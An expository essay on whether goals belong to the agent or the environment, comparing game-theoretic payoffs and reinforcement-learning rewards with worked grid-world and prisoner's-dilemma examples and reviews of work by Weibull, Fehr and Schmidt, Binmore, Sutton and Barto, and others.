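# Do an agent's goals belong to its environment or to the agent? Payoffs and rewards in game theory and reinforcement learning

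## What does it mean for a goal to belong to the environment or to the agent?

Reinforcement learning and game theory are two mathematical theories of goal-directed behaviour. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines game theory as the study of how the choices of several agents interact to produce outcomes, judged by the agents' own preferences. Both theories represent a goal as a number to maximise, and people who work in both fields often treat "reward" and "payoff" as synonyms.

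However, a payoff in game theory describes what a particular player prefers, while a reward in reinforcement learning usually comes from outside the agent, along with everything else it observes, and is the same for any agent in the same position.

### Agents, environments and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with. A robot's motors and battery usually count as environment, even though they are inside its body, because the decision-making program can influence them but cannot set them at will. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward follows.

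For example, a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid, and the door is in the top-right corner. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and it observes which square it is on. If its sensor detected only whether it was next to a wall, eight of the nine squares would look the same, and the environment would be "partially observable". Reaching the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed so far. The policy "go up if possible, otherwise go right" brings the robot to the door in four moves.

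The return is the total reward over the episode, usually discounted. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯. With γ = 0.95, the four-move route has a return of 0.95³, about 0.86, and a six-move detour has a return of 0.95⁵, about 0.77. With γ = 1, both routes have a return of 1, so the shorter route is no better.

The discount factor is therefore part of the goal, and choosing a different one can change which agent does better. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a proposal for measuring machine intelligence, compares two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. The other explores for 80 steps, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per step. Their totals are about 90 and 36 after 100 steps, and about 900 and 936 after 1,000. But with a discount factor of 0.95, the explorer never catches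 up. Its return is about 4, against 18 for the other agent, because rewards much more than 20 steps away hardly count.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

Game theory has its own terms for this kind of situation. *Testing game theory* (Weibull, 2000) defines a game in three layers. The game form specifies who moves when, what each player knows at that moment, and every possible course of play. Adding the material consequences of each course of play, usually sums of money, gives a game protocol. The protocol becomes a game only when the modeller adds each player's preferences.

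A strategy specifies what a player will do at every point where that player may have to choose. Payoffs are numbers that represent the player's preferences, including preferences over gambles. The player prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected payoff.

In this game protocol, two people who can't see each other choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows how many dollars each receives, with the row player's amount first.

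| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 7, 7 | 3, 8 |
| **Row player defects** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

Suppose both players care only about their own money, so that the payoffs equal the dollars. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns a player more whatever the other does. It earns $8 instead of $7 if the other player cooperates, and $4 instead of $3 if the other player defects. If both defect, they get $4 each, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one, even though both players would get $7 if they both cooperated.

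Changing the players can change the game even if the money table stays the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that consequences need not be material and can include feeling guilty. If, for both players, the guilt of exploiting a cooperator weighs as much as losing two dollars, the payoff from doing so drops from 8 to 6, which is less than the 7 from mutual cooperation. Defecting is still better against a defector, so neither player now has a dominant strategy, and mutual cooperation has become a Nash equilibrium alongside mutual defection.

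### Two places to put the goal

Reinforcement learning software usually makes the reward part of the environment. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used library that standardises how learning programs connect to environments. Each environment has a "step" method that takes the agent's action, computes the next state, and returns a new observation and a reward. The underlying formal model consists of states, actions, a transition function, observations, an observation function, a distribution of starting states, and a reward function, which defines the agent's task. The same arrangement is also used in environments for current models that work with images and text. In *VisGym* (2026), the step function returns a reward of zero until the episode ends, and then computes a final score from the state of the environment.

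Under this convention a full description of the environment is also a full description of the task. Legg and Hutter draw that consequence themselves: to test an agent in any given way, it is enough to define the environment. Their illustration is a game in which two 50-cent coins go up in the air and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The dollar is part of the definition of the game, so every agent that enters it has the task of guessing well. (With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time.)

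The alternative is to leave the reward function out of the environment. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023), a study of agents that set their own goals in a text-based world called ScienceWorld, defines a "reward-less" environment by its states, actions, transitions, observations and observation function. Each agent has its own reward function, which takes a state, an action and a goal and returns 1 for success and 0 otherwise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) also defines an environment without a reward, as a rule that gives the probability of the next observation given everything that has happened so far. It states goals separately, as preferences defined without reference to the environment.

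If the 1 at the door is part of the nine-square floor plan, every robot that starts in the corner has the same task. Otherwise, one robot's goal may be to reach the door, another's to visit every square, and a third's to stay where it is. We then have to look at the robot, as well as the floor plan, to know what counts as success.

In Weibull's terms, an environment without a reward is much like a game form. An environment with a reward can be read in two ways. If the reward is like the dollars in the table, a measurable consequence that an agent might or might not care about, the environment is a game protocol. If the agent's goal is by definition to maximise that reward, the environment already contains the payoffs and is a complete game. Reinforcement learning normally uses the second reading, and much of the confusion between it and game theory comes from switching between the two readings.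 *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists an emphasis on modelling environments rather than agents among the field's implicit assumptions.

### Four meanings of "subjective"

People often call a goal subjective when a model places it in the agent. This use of "subjective" conflates four claims, each of which can be true when the others are false.

A goal may belong to the agent in the sense that the agent computes it internally, as when a robot turns its own battery reading into a reward. This does not imply that agents differ, since a factory could build a thousand of these robots with the same formula. The modeller can also redraw the boundary between agent and environment. Gershman (2025) observes in *Subjective functions* that one can treat hunger, which looks like a property of the agent, as part of the environment's state and keep the standard framework.

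Saying that a goal belongs to the agent may mean that it differs between agents in the same situation. Of two people who face the money table, one may count only her own dollars while the other counts both players' dollars. The first does best to defect whatever her partner does. The second always does best to cooperate, because cooperating raises the joint total from 11 to 14 if her partner cooperates and from 8 to 11 if her partner defects. Such differences can also come from outside the agents, as when a simulation sends each of several learning agents a different reward.

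A goal may also belong to the agent in the sense that the agent can choose or change it. The agent in Gershman's model picks a goal state and receives a reward of 1 only there. On the nine-square floor, it might aim for the centre square and then pick another once it arrives. This meaning differs from the previous two, because thirst arises inside a person and varies from one person to the next, but nobody chooses it.

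Or it may mean that only the agent's beliefs are its own. Two players of the coin game both want dollars. One believes the coins are fair and guesses one head, while the other believes each coin lands heads nine times in ten and guesses two. A spectator who inferred different goals from their different guesses would be wrong. The game theory concept of subjective equilibrium is "subjective" in this sense. It describes players who act on personal beliefs that their experience never contradicts.

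Authors who use the word tend to combine several of these claims. Gershman calls a signal exogenous if its definition depends on no feature of the agent, so that it applies uniformly to any agent. A subjective function's definition does depend on the agent's features. This definition covers internal computation and differences between agents, and Gershman's model adds choice. Bowling and colleagues use "subjective goals" more narrowly, to mean preferences over the agent's own stream of observations and actions.

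All four claims are about how to model a goal. They don't address whether values are objectively true. Someone who believes cruelty is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks can still write down a game in which one player enjoys cruelty, and putting a reward in the environment's code does not make it correct.

### Designer, environment score and agent

An environment does not have goals in the way a player does. Somebody wrote its reward function, most often a person who programmed it explicitly, as Mathewson (2024) notes in *The Reward Problem*. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the function's purpose as encouraging the agent to behave in the way the user desires, but it may reward something else. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* distinguishes the task as a designer, Alice, thinks of it from the reward that is supposed to convey it to a learning agent, Bob.

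This gives three goals, which may differ. The designer's objective is the measure the designer uses to judge the agent. The environment reward, also called extrinsic reward, is the score that the task defines for any agent. The internal reward is what the agent's learning algorithm maximises, and it may include an intrinsic part that the agent computes for itself.

The designer's goal, the environment reward and the agent's internal reward can all differ, even on a grid of nine squares. Suppose the designer wants the robot to carry a parcel to the door. The environment reward is still 1 for reaching the door, with or without the parcel, so a robot that drops the parcel at the start scores as well as one that delivers it. Suppose also that the robot's learning algorithm adds a bonus of 0.1 for each square the robot has not visited before, perhaps to make it explore until it finds the door.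 This bonus doesn't depend on the parcel either. With γ = 0.95, the direct route has an internal return of about 1.23, while a tour through all nine squares that reaches the door on the eighth move has about 1.37. The algorithm will therefore favour the tour, even though the environment reward alone gives the tour a return of 0.70 and the direct route 0.86.

The behaviour that training produces can also differ from what the internal reward favours. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric, which is the output of the reward function, from the target states that the learned policy leads the agent to pursue. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. A program can earn plenty of reward in training without being a reward optimizer.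 If training rewards the robot for reaching the door, and the door is always in the top-right corner, the robot may learn to go to that corner and still head there after somebody moves the door to the top left.

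## Why does game theory treat payoffs as facts about the players?

Game theorists use payoffs to work out what people will choose. People who face the same consequences don't all make the same choice, so the payoffs have to come from the players. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen write in *Philosophy of Game Theory* that one of the theory's most important principles is that payoffs include every consideration that may affect a player's choice. Only beliefs are excluded. The payoffs therefore include guilt, spite and affection for the other player as well as a wish for money.

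### Payoffs from gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, showed how to turn such a mixture of motives into numbers by looking at preferences between gambles.

Take a player who faces the money table and cares only about her own dollars. She may leave with $8, $7, $4 or $3. Give the best of these a payoff of 1 and the worst a payoff of 0. Now offer her a choice between $7 for certain and a gamble that pays $8 with probability p and $3 otherwise. If p is close to 1 she takes the gamble, and if it is close to 0 she takes the $7. Somewhere in between she is indifferent, and the value of p at that point is her payoff for $7. Suppose it is 0.9, and that the same procedure gives 0.3 for $4. (Someone who cared only about the average number of dollars would have 0.8 and 0.2, so this player is a little cautious. Even for a selfish person, payoffs need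 not be proportional to money.)

The procedure works only if her preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. She must be able to compare any two gambles, and she must not prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For each intermediate outcome, some value of p must make her indifferent. And if she swaps one prize in a gamble for something she likes equally well, she must like the new gamble as much as the old one.

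The argument depends mainly on this condition about swapping. Suppose a gamble pays $7 or $4 with equal chances. She can replace the $7 with a 0.9 chance of $8, and the $4 with a 0.3 chance of $8, with $3 otherwise in both cases. The gamble then amounts to a 0.6 chance of $8 and a 0.4 chance of $3. That 0.6 is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, the payoffs of $7 and $4, so it is the expected payoff of the original gamble. Every gamble reduces in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and she prefers whichever gamble gives her the larger chance, so she acts as if she were maximising expected payoff, whether or not she has ever calculated one.

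The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Let u be the payoffs just constructed, and let v be any other set of numbers whose expected values rank gambles as she does. Since $7 is as good to her as its equivalent gamble, v($7) must equal 0.9 × v($8) + 0.1 × v($3). The same reasoning for any amount x gives

v(x) = v($3) + u(x) × [v($8) − v($3)].

So v is u multiplied by a positive number, with a constant added, much as Fahrenheit is a rescaled Celsius. The numbers are otherwise unique. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between two steps in her payoffs, so we can meaningfully say that the step from $4 to $7 matters six times as much to her as the step from $7 to $8. But if we multiply her payoffs by 100 and leave her partner's as they are, we have the same game, so we can't meaningfully say that she gets more out of $7 than her partner does, or add their payoffs together as we could add dollars.

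A player with a dominant strategy can choose it just by ranking the outcomes, without knowing how likely each of her partner's moves is. But when a player has no dominant strategy and is unsure what her partner will do, each of her strategies is a gamble, and the sizes of the gaps between payoffs also matter.

### From a game form to a game

Weibull shows where these preferences enter a game by building a simplified version of the ultimatum game in stages. The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment in which a proposer suggests how to split some money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything.

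In the game form, the proposer chooses between an equal split and a lopsided one. The equal split ends the interaction, while the responder can accept or reject the lopsided one, so there are three possible courses of play. Adding money turns the form into a protocol. With $100, for example, each player gets $50 from the equal split. If the responder accepts the lopsided split, the proposer gets $90 and the responder gets $10. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. The protocol becomes a game once each player has a payoff for each course of play.

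Weibull assigns payoffs to the course of play instead of to the final sums of money, because people may care how they came by the money. You might turn down $10 if you knew it was stolen. In an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues that Weibull discusses, whether responders rejected a lopsided offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. The results suggest that more responders would accept $10 out of $100 if the proposer's only alternative had been to keep it all. So an analyst can't study the responder's decision apart from the rest of the game. Weibull guesses that most people would choose "$10 for me and $90 for a stranger" over "nothing for either of us", but many of them reject the same split when the stranger offers it.

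If we rule out ties, each player can rank the three courses of play in six ways, so this one protocol could be any of 36 games. We usually solve such a game by reasoning backwards, working out what the responder would do with a lopsided offer and then what the proposer would do knowing that. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which every player's plan is still best from any point the game might reach. In 18 of the games this reasoning leads to the equal split, in 9 to a lopsided offer that the responder accepts, and in 9 to one that she rejects.

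Early experimenters predicted that the proposer would make the lopsided offer and the responder would accept it. Weibull lists five hypotheses behind that prediction:

- H1: the responder prefers accepting the lopsided offer to rejecting it.
- H2: the responder acts on her preferences.
- H3: the proposer knows that H1 and H2 are true, or thinks it likely enough.
- H4: the proposer prefers an accepted lopsided offer to the equal split.
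- H5: the proposer acts on his own knowledge and preferences.

People don't play the full ultimatum game as predicted. According to Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, the vast majority of offers are between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, almost none are below 20 per cent, and responders frequently reject low offers. Samuelson (2004), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, reviews attempts to eliminate this result with larger sums, more experienced players, greater anonymity and different countries. Some of these changes affect the result, but no combination produces the selfish outcome reliably enough to dismiss the rest of the evidence.

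Many readers thought this refuted subgame-perfect equilibrium. Weibull replies that the experiments showed only that H1 to H5 are not all true, and that H1 was never generally true. Suppose the proposer is entirely selfish, and the responder likes the equal split best but would rather reject a lopsided offer than accept it. The proposer reasons backwards, sees that she would reject a lopsided offer, and offers the equal split. An experimenter who observes equal splits between such people has observed subgame-perfect equilibrium, but has mistaken it for a violation because the model's payoffs were wrong.

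Preferences don't explain every failure, though. In chess, H2 and H5 fail because nobody knows how to play optimally. Weibull also describes a contest in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If everyone wants to win, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, yet people's choices range widely. Rosemarie Nagel found much the same with only two players, where the lower number always wins, so 0 is never worse than any other choice. A few people in these contests wanted a close relative to win, but most of the others had probably not thought it through.

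When players' preferences depend on each other's, there may be no single set of payoffs. Weibull imagines a coin toss that decides which of two people divides a sum of money, where each wants to be generous exactly when the other does. Both could be generous or both selfish, so the same two people and the same protocol are consistent with two different games. There may also be no game at all. Suppose a younger sibling always adopts the older one's preferences, while the older one always wants to differ. No pair of preferences satisfies both. Weibull expects most situations that economists study to lack such dependence, but when it exists, payoffs are facts about the pair and not about each player separately.

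### Three games from one money table

The money table is a protocol too, and with selfish players it becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose instead that each player's payoff is her own money plus w times the other player's money. Against a cooperator, she gets 7 + 7w from cooperating and 8 + 3w from defecting. Against a defector, she gets 3 + 8w from cooperating and 4 + 4w from defecting. Whatever her partner does, switching from defecting to cooperating costs her $1 and earns her partner $4, so cooperating is better when w is above 1/4. Cooperation is then the dominant strategy, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Because w applies to the partner's dollars, this doesn't require comparing one person's payoffs with another's.

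Fehr and Schmidt propose a different formula, for people who dislike unequal outcomes. With two players, it is

payoff = own money − a × (how far she is behind) − b × (how far she is ahead).

Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so a is at least as large as b. They also assume that b is at least 0 and less than 1. Someone who is ahead and has b = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With b = 1, she would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on a. Someone who is behind and has a = 4 will give up a dollar if that costs the other player $1.25, and Fehr and Schmidt think some people in bargaining experiments feel this strongly.

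In the money table, the lone defector is $5 ahead, so her payoff is 8 − 5b, which is less than the 7 from mutual cooperation if b is above 1/5. The lone cooperator's payoff is 3 − 5a, which is always less than the 4 from mutual defection. So if both players have b above 1/5, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and they are the only ones in which neither player randomizes.

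Here are the row player's payoffs for all three kinds of player, with w = 0.5 for the altruist and a = b = 0.5 for the player who dislikes inequality.

| Row player, column player | Dollars | Selfish | Altruistic | Averse to inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 7, 7 | 7 | 10.5 | 7 |
| Cooperates, defects | 3, 8 | 3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Defects, cooperates | 8, 3 | 8 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
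| Defects, defects | 4, 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Unlike the altruist, the player in the last column needs to know something about her partner. If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability p, then cooperating is worth 7p + 0.5(1 − p) to her and defecting is worth 5.5p + 4(1 − p), so she cooperates only if p is above 0.7. Two such people may both defect because neither trusts the other enough, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. If one of them learns that her partner is selfish, she will defect as well.

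Real people do cooperate in such experiments. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls the entries in its tables material payoffs and makes no claim about utility. Its most robust finding, across three experiments with 1,993 participants, was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays more relative to mutual defection. The amounts would make no difference to selfish players. Both of the other formulas fit the finding. If mutual cooperation paid $10 and lone defection $11, with the other amounts unchanged, the altruist's threshold would fall from 1/4 to 1/7 and the threshold for b from 1/5 to 1/8, so more people would clear either one.

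Social psychologists take a similar step from protocol to game. Harold Kelley and John Thibaut distinguished a "given matrix" from an "effective matrix", as *Self-Interest and Beyond* (Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues, 2007) explains. The given matrix reflects basic preferences that have nothing to do with the other person, such as which film you would rather see. You transform it according to your orientation towards the other person, and the resulting effective matrix is a better guide to what you will do. If the dollars are the given matrix, a player who maximises the joint total (w = 1) will cooperate, and one who maximises her lead over her partner will defect. A player who cares only about minimising the difference will want to match her partner, and is as happy with $4 each as with $7 each.

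The given matrix is not quite Weibull's protocol, since it already contains a person's tastes. Kelley and Thibaut were also describing a process inside the person, which may be deliberate or nearly automatic. A game theorist can find the equilibrium from the effective matrix alone, and doesn't need to know how the player arrived at it. (Programmers who give learning agents social rewards write similar transformations into code.)

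### Summaries of choices or states of mind?

Researchers disagree about whether the effective matrix describes anything in a person's head. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena that, like electrons, we can't observe directly. The opposing view, behaviourism, is that preferences and beliefs are only constructs for redescribing behaviour.

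The game theorist Ken Binmore has repeatedly defended a behaviourist reading of payoffs. Lehtinen (2011) describes his method in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. To fill in the game's table, we ask what the row player would do if she knew that her partner had cooperated. If she would defect, we write a larger number for lone defection than for mutual cooperation. Then we ask the same question about a partner who has defected. The numbers record her choices, so Binmore considers it a fallacy to say that she defects because defecting has the higher payoff. On this reading, if she cooperates, the game was not a prisoner's dilemma.

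One attraction of this view is that it requires no psychology. Gintis (2005) points out in *Behavioral Game Theory and Contemporary Economic Theory* that the mathematics requires only consistent preferences, and that models of rational choice have worked very well for animal behaviour even though nobody thinks fruit flies and spiders deliberate much.

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon revealed preference, and that game theory makes the reasons especially clear. Lehtinen develops the case in detail. If a player's choices in a game defined her payoffs in that game, there would be nothing left to predict. Her choices also couldn't define all of her payoffs, because she never gets to choose between all of the outcomes. In the money table she chooses a row, and her partner's choice determines which of the two outcomes in that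 row she gets. Binmore's two questions are about a different situation, in which her partner has already moved and she faces an ordinary decision.

A player's choices in a game can also be misleading about his preferences. In an example of Lehtinen's, one player goes left or right, and a second player then picks the outcome. On the left, she picks between outcomes worth 2 and 0 to the first player, and on the right, between outcomes worth 3 and 0 to him. Her own payoffs lead her to pick the 2 on the left and the 0 on the right. So the first player goes left and gets 2, though he would have liked the 3 best. Anyone who defined his preferences by his choice would wrongly conclude that he prefers the 2 to the 3.

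Hausman gives an example of a preference that no choice could reveal, even outside the game. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and she decides whether to accept. Darcy prefers acceptance to refusal, but he can never choose between them because that choice is hers.

Beliefs add to the difficulty, because people who want the same thing can choose differently if their beliefs differ, as the two players of the coin game did. A similar ambiguity arises when inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour.

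The economist Amartya Sen gives another argument, in which a polite guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the apple when it is the only one. She seems to prefer an apple to no apple and also no apple to an apple. Binmore answers that the modeller has described the outcomes badly, because taking the last apple is a breach of etiquette and therefore a different outcome from taking one of two. Lehtinen accepts the redescription but asks how the modeller knew to make it. The guest's choices alone don't reveal that she cares about etiquette. The modeller has to know something about what goes on in her mind, and revealed preference was supposed to make that unnecessary.

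Binmore can adopt a weaker reading, in which payoffs describe what a player would choose if someone offered her the outcomes directly. Lehtinen finds this acceptable. But Binmore could then no longer claim that payoffs rest only on observed behaviour, and the theorist would still have to work out what the player will do in the game itself. This is easy in a prisoner's dilemma, where any player who maximises expected payoff will defect. But defection then follows from an assumption that she is rational, and it is conceivable that a player would irrationally cooperate in a real prisoner's dilemma.

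Lehtinen seems right that a player's choices in a game can't define her payoffs in it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what underlies a disposition to choose. Hausman treats preferences as "total subjective comparative evaluations" in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, meaning that they take into account everything the person thinks relevant. The behaviourist view still has defenders, and Beck (2024) argues against its revival in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. On either view, the payoffs belong to the player and can't be worked out from the money table alone.

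### Can adjustable payoffs explain anything at all?

If a modeller may always redescribe the outcomes or adjust the payoffs, it is hard to see what behaviour could count against the theory. In the small ultimatum game, every course of play is the subgame-perfect outcome of at least nine of the 36 games. Binmore grants that in a finite game where players see all earlier moves, any behaviour fits backward reasoning "if we are allowed to fill in the payoffs after the event".

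Experimenters can try to establish the payoffs before the game is played. Weibull proposes that they ask people to rank the possible courses of play. They can also infer preferences from a separate task. Gintis describes an experiment in which James Andreoni and John Miller gave people money they could share with someone who had no say in the split, and varied how much the other person received for each dollar given up. Three-quarters of the participants gave something away.

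Andreoni and Miller also checked whether each person's choices were consistent with a single stable set of preferences. A person would fail this test if she split $10 evenly when each dollar given up brought the other person $1, but kept all $10 when each dollar brought $4. In the first case she preferred $5 each to keeping everything. In the second she could have had $5 each with money to spare, but she preferred to keep everything, so no stable preference fits both choices. In the experiment, 98 per cent of participants passed. Participants' preferences were not always kind. When giving more to the other person also earned the giver more, 23 per cent sacrificed some of their own money to hold the other person's down.

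Such measurements yield testable predictions for the money table, where a player who cooperates gives up $1 to bring her partner $4. Suppose someone makes that trade in the sharing task while she is still ahead. Her w is then at least 1/4 by the altruism formula. Her b is at least 1/5 by Fehr and Schmidt's formula, because giving up the dollar shrinks her lead by $5. Unless she is exactly at the threshold, both formulas predict that she will cooperate if she knows her partner has cooperated. If she knows her partner has defected, the altruism formula still predicts that she will cooperate, but Fehr and Schmidt's predicts that she will defect.

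How well this works depends on how far preferences carry over from one situation to another. Falk's responders cared about the proposer's alternatives, which suggests that preferences don't always carry over. Binmore makes a similar point against Fehr and Schmidt. People's behaviour in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas changes markedly as they gain experience, so a formula fitted to beginners will predict experienced players badly.

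Samuelson worries more about letting the meaning of "fairness" change with the context. The more it changes, the less useful fairness is in a theory, however much people care about it. In one experiment, for example, people settled on very unequal divisions in a game where more equal ones would have left both players worse off. Explaining this result by saying that fairness is subtler than equality would make the concept less useful. Samuelson defends Fehr and Schmidt's formula because it makes clear predictions in new situations, even though it leaves out some of what motivates people.

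## Why does reinforcement learning put the reward in the environment, and should it?

Game theorists study players who already have goals, whereas reinforcement learning researchers build their agents and have to give them goals. They usually do this by putting the reward in the environment, which they justify with a rule about where the agent ends and the environment begins.

### The boundary rule

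Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto argue in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, that anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. A person's muscles and sense organs are therefore part of the environment, as are a robot's motors. The boundary doesn't depend on what the agent knows. An agent can know exactly how its actions lead to rewards and still face a hard task, just as you can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

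Sutton and Barto put the reward computation outside the agent, though they accept that animals and robots presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies. They argue that the computation defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. In one of their examples, a robot that collects empty drink cans gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. If the learning program could choose these rewards, it could give itself a million for standing still and would have no reason to look for cans.

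The rest of the boundary between agent and environment can move. We could describe a driver's actions as pressing pedals, twitching muscles, turning the tyres or choosing where to go. Sutton and Barto leave readers to decide whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these descriptions. In a complicated robot, one agent's decisions may be part of the environment of another agent that carries them out.

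### One signal for every goal

Legg and Hutter also put the reward in the environment, but to solve a different problem. They wanted to measure how well any machine achieves goals in a wide range of environments, so they needed a way to tell the machine what its goal was. Building a goal into each agent would limit it to that goal. Explaining the goal in words would require a command of language that even dogs and cats lack.

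They settled on giving the agent rewards, as animal trainers do. Each perception consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In a simple temperature task, for example, the environment might send (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) or (hot, 0.3). In a narrow sense, the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but in a broader sense it can be anything, because the environment can reward winning a game, solving a puzzle or keeping warm.

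Putting the reward in the environment makes agents easy to compare. If two programs enter the same environment, the same rule scores both, so any difference in their totals comes from the programs or from luck. But an agent has to learn what is rewarded as well as how to get it, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that tests of this kind don't separate the two. A robot that does badly on the nine-square floor may be bad at finding its way, or it may never have discovered that the door gives a reward.

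These are good reasons for a designer or an examiner to keep control of the reward, but they don't show that a goal is a fact about the world outside the agent.

### The critic in the animal's head

Barto himself helped to complicate the textbook picture, in which a "critic" in the environment evaluates the agent's behaviour and sends it a reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) points out that an animal's critic is in its head, and therefore divides the environment in two. The external environment contains food, predators and other animals. The internal environment contains the critic and the rest of the animal's motivational system. The decision-making agent and its internal environment together make up what we would ordinarily call the organism. A pat on the head, for example, comes from the external environment and becomes a reward only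 when the internal environment turns it into one.

Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, add that the critic can monitor blood sugar, body temperature and memories as well as outside events. Since the division adds detail to the standard picture without changing it, they conclude that the standard theory already covers rewards that come from within. In their model "all reward is intrinsic", so they distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic reward by purpose instead. They call a reward extrinsic if its designer made it for one particular problem, and intrinsic if it helps the agent learn a wide class of problems.

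This distinction matters because researchers usually write a new reward function for every problem, such as 1 for winning at backgammon and 0 for losing. Chentanez and colleagues think a sophisticated motivational system should not need redesigning each time. An animal's hunger, for example, works the same way after the animal moves to a new forest.

Sutton and Barto's rule still applies, since the animal can't set its own critic at will. But "environment" then includes most of the animal as well as the forest.

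### The three dogmas

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan object more broadly to how much of the theory is about environments. They point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no agreed model of an agent. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Q-learning, a popular learning algorithm, is one example of what might go on inside an agent, but it isn't a general definition of an agent.

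Abel and his co-authors call this imbalance the "environment spotlight". They argue that it has made it hard to define even familiar families of agents precisely, or to study in general how limited resources and the position of the agent-environment boundary affect an agent.

Their other two dogmas are the assumption that learning means finding a solution and then stopping, and the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. They would abandon the first in favour of agents that keep adapting, and keep the second but pay attention to the conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it.

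A researcher could develop a full theory of agents and still leave the reward function in the environment. The criticism is relevant here because, in the standard model, the reward function is the only description of the agent's goals. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, remark that the reward hypothesis is the closest the standard model comes to a theory of the agent.

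Hamidi and Deacon use biology to respond to all three dogmas. They argue that adaptation is more than improvement towards a fixed target, because evolution also keeps producing new ways of life that can't be ranked on one scale. Grass, for example, is neither a better nor a worse solution than grasshoppers. They also doubt that an animal maximises its drives. Blood sugar and temperature have lethal limits, so a drive is more like a requirement to stay within bounds.

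Hamidi and Deacon are stricter about agency than Abel and his co-authors. They argue that if an engineer supplies an agent's reward, the agent's standards of success are not its own, and that adding a curiosity bonus just replaces one human-designed objective with another. Animals get their rewards from the levels their bodies maintain. Evolution set those levels, but evolution can't begin until something can already maintain and copy itself, so Hamidi and Deacon trace goals back to the origin of life. They describe a simple chemical system in which a set of catalysts and the container around them keep rebuilding each other, though either process alone would eventually stop. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting, regardless of what any observer wants from it. They acknowledge that they haven't shown how anything similar would work in a brain.

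This argument is about where goals come from, and it doesn't settle where a model should put them. Evolution gave animals hunger, and an engineer could copy that hunger into a robot, with the same rules for when it rises and what relieves it. The same equations would describe hunger in both, despite its different origins.

### Moving hunger across the boundary

Those equations can put hunger on either side of the boundary, as Gershman's remark about hunger suggested.

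Suppose an animal sits by a berry bush and at every step either eats or rests. It is either hungry or full. Eating when hungry is worth 1 and makes the animal full. Eating when full is worth −1, because it feels sick, and it stays full. Resting is worth 0, and the animal is hungry at the next step.

We can describe this with the reward in the agent. The environment is then just a bush, the same for every animal that visits it, and the agent keeps track of its own hunger and works out its own reward. Or we can put the reward in the environment by giving the environment two states, "bush and hungry" and "bush and full". The environment updates the hunger and sends the reward, and the agent only chooses what to do.

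In general, let s be the state of the outside world, h the animal's hunger and a its action. The world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The body then sets the new hunger by a rule, h′ = g(h, s, a, s′), and the reward is R(s, h, a). To move everything into the environment, define a larger state x = (s, h). Its transition probabilities are

P(x′ | x, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if h′ = g(h, s, a, s′), and 0 otherwise,

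and its reward is R(x, a), which is the same function as before.

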